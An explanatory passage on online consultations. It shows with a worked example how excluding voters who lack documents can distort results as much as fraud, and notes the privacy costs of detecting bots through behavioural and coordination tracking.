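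Excluding legitimate voters can also distort a result as much as fraud does. Suppose two equally large groups disagree in a consultation, and 20% of one group and 5% of the other lack the necessary documents. If everyone with documents takes part, the first group will cast 80 votes for every 95 from the second, and a tie becomes 46% to 54%. An attacker would need a great many forged votes to create the same eight-point gap. An operator can reduce the distortion by offering several ways to qualify, such as an in-person appointment for people without a passport or smartphone, and by publishing verified and unverified votes separately.

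Detecting bots without identity checks still raises privacy problems. Behavioural detection records how people type, move the mouse and connect to the internet, usually without their noticing, and coordination detection requires a record of what each account does. A dissident may be safer with a credential that hides their name than on a site that requires no name but logs every keystroke.
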